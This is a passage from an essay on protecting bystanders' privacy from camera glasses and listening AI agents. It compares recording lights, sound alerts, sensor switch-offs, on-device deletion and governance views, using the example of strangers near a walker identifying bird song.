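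### Notice, filtering and refusal

Meta's glasses show a small light while they record, but people easily miss such lights, even on devices they are using themselves. Pixel Envy's *Meta’s Ray-Bans Are Alarming for Privacy in Private Spaces, Not in Public* quotes Brian X. Chen of the New York Times, who took 200 photos and videos in public and saw nobody look at the light. That is one reporter's experience, but it fits what people say in surveys.

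In *Mind the Gap*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 525 people in China, asking 232 to answer as wearers of camera glasses and 293 as bystanders. Only 41% of the bystanders and 35% of the wearers thought a light was sufficient. Sound alerts had the most support, from 72% of bystanders and 59% of wearers. Bystanders wanted to be asked for consent in advance more than wearers were willing to ask, especially in a gym full of strangers.

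For a second study, the researchers asked ten designers and researchers and ten users of camera glasses to rate 12 remedies. These are the average ratings for privacy protection, out of seven, for four of them:

| Remedy | Researchers and designers | Glasses users |
|---|---|---|
| Recording switches off automatically in sensitive places | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| The glasses ask permission through the bystander's phone | 5.6 | 5.8 |
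| Software blurs the faces of people who have not agreed | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| A ring of lights shows that the glasses are recording | 3.9 | 5.7 |

The participants judged descriptions, pictures and mock-ups, so their ratings show what sounded protective, not what worked. Their objections still explain why a promising idea may fail. Sound alerts were popular in the survey, but one glasses user called a loud announcement during a photograph "so awkward". Another asked what use it was to know about a recording they couldn't stop.

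In *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* (2025), Bukhari, Sajid and colleagues considered bystanders who are busy reading or filling in a form. Seven students imagined five kinds of notice and, when the situation was private, preferred combinations of light, sound and phone alerts to purely visual notices. The group was too small to establish much. For the strangers near the bird, a spoken notice from the phone would probably work best, though it might scare the bird away.

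Some devices limit what they collect from other people instead of warning them. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) describes MeMic, which turns on its microphone only when it detects vibrations from the wearer's own speech. It can still record a bystander who talks at the same time as the wearer. It would also miss the bird's song, since the walker would be quiet while listening.

Discarding speech on the device suits the bird-song request better. *WSCoach* (2025) describes a wearable device that listens for words its user wants to avoid and deletes the audio immediately after processing it. Three of its 12 users still worried about sensitive speech, and the people they spoke to had not agreed to any processing. Deletion reduces the harm, but bystanders have to trust the owner that it happens.

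Switching sensors off in certain places requires nothing from bystanders, which helps explain its high rating. It suits changing rooms and clinics, but participants noted that GPS cannot distinguish between floors of a building. It would not help on a public path, where people have good reasons both to record and to talk privately.

Bystanders could also refuse through a gesture, a marker on their clothes or a signal from their phone. None of the glasses users chose gestures for public places, and some participants objected that refusal signals put the work on the person whose privacy is at risk. A signal also works only if every manufacturer obeys it. Asking each person's permission instead burdens the wearer, and *VueBuds* (2026), which describes earbuds with cameras, notes that this doesn't scale to crowds.

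### What each view can offer the two strangers

A permission prompt cannot obtain the strangers' consent, because the walker has no authority to give it for them. Supporters of prompts can point out that the walker sees the strangers, whom the agent may not detect. A prompt could remind the walker to wait until they have passed or to ask them. That protection depends on the walker's courtesy, and it disappears when the agent records without being asked.

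The maker of a phone's operating system could do more to protect bystanders, because it can apply one rule to every app. It could remove speech before passing sound to an agent that only needs birdsong, or delete a recording when a second check found no wake word. A certifier could play a conversation near each assistant and measure how much of it reached the provider. However, the maker's customers are phone owners, so it might resist a rule that protected bystanders but made its phones less useful.

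Contextual integrity at least accounts for the strangers, since the subject of the information is one of its five parameters. Software that applied the theory could block the transfer of their voices to a bird-identification service. But it would have to process the audio first, and it might misjudge what the strangers would accept.

Fixed technical limits protect the strangers even if nobody notices they are there. If the phone identifies the bird without using a server, their words never leave the phone. For a short request, this is the best protection any of the five views offers. It does much less for people near a blind person whose assistant needs to describe everyone in the street.

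Only the view that the people being sensed should govern collection gives bystanders a say. Two strangers can't negotiate over a ten-second recording, and volunteers in projects such as PEIR decided what to do with their own data, not for the people they passed. But a public panel that included people who don't use agents could decide where sensors must stay off and whether a provider may keep a bystander's voice. Phone makers would then have to build those decisions into the software, because bystanders couldn't check every phone that passed them.
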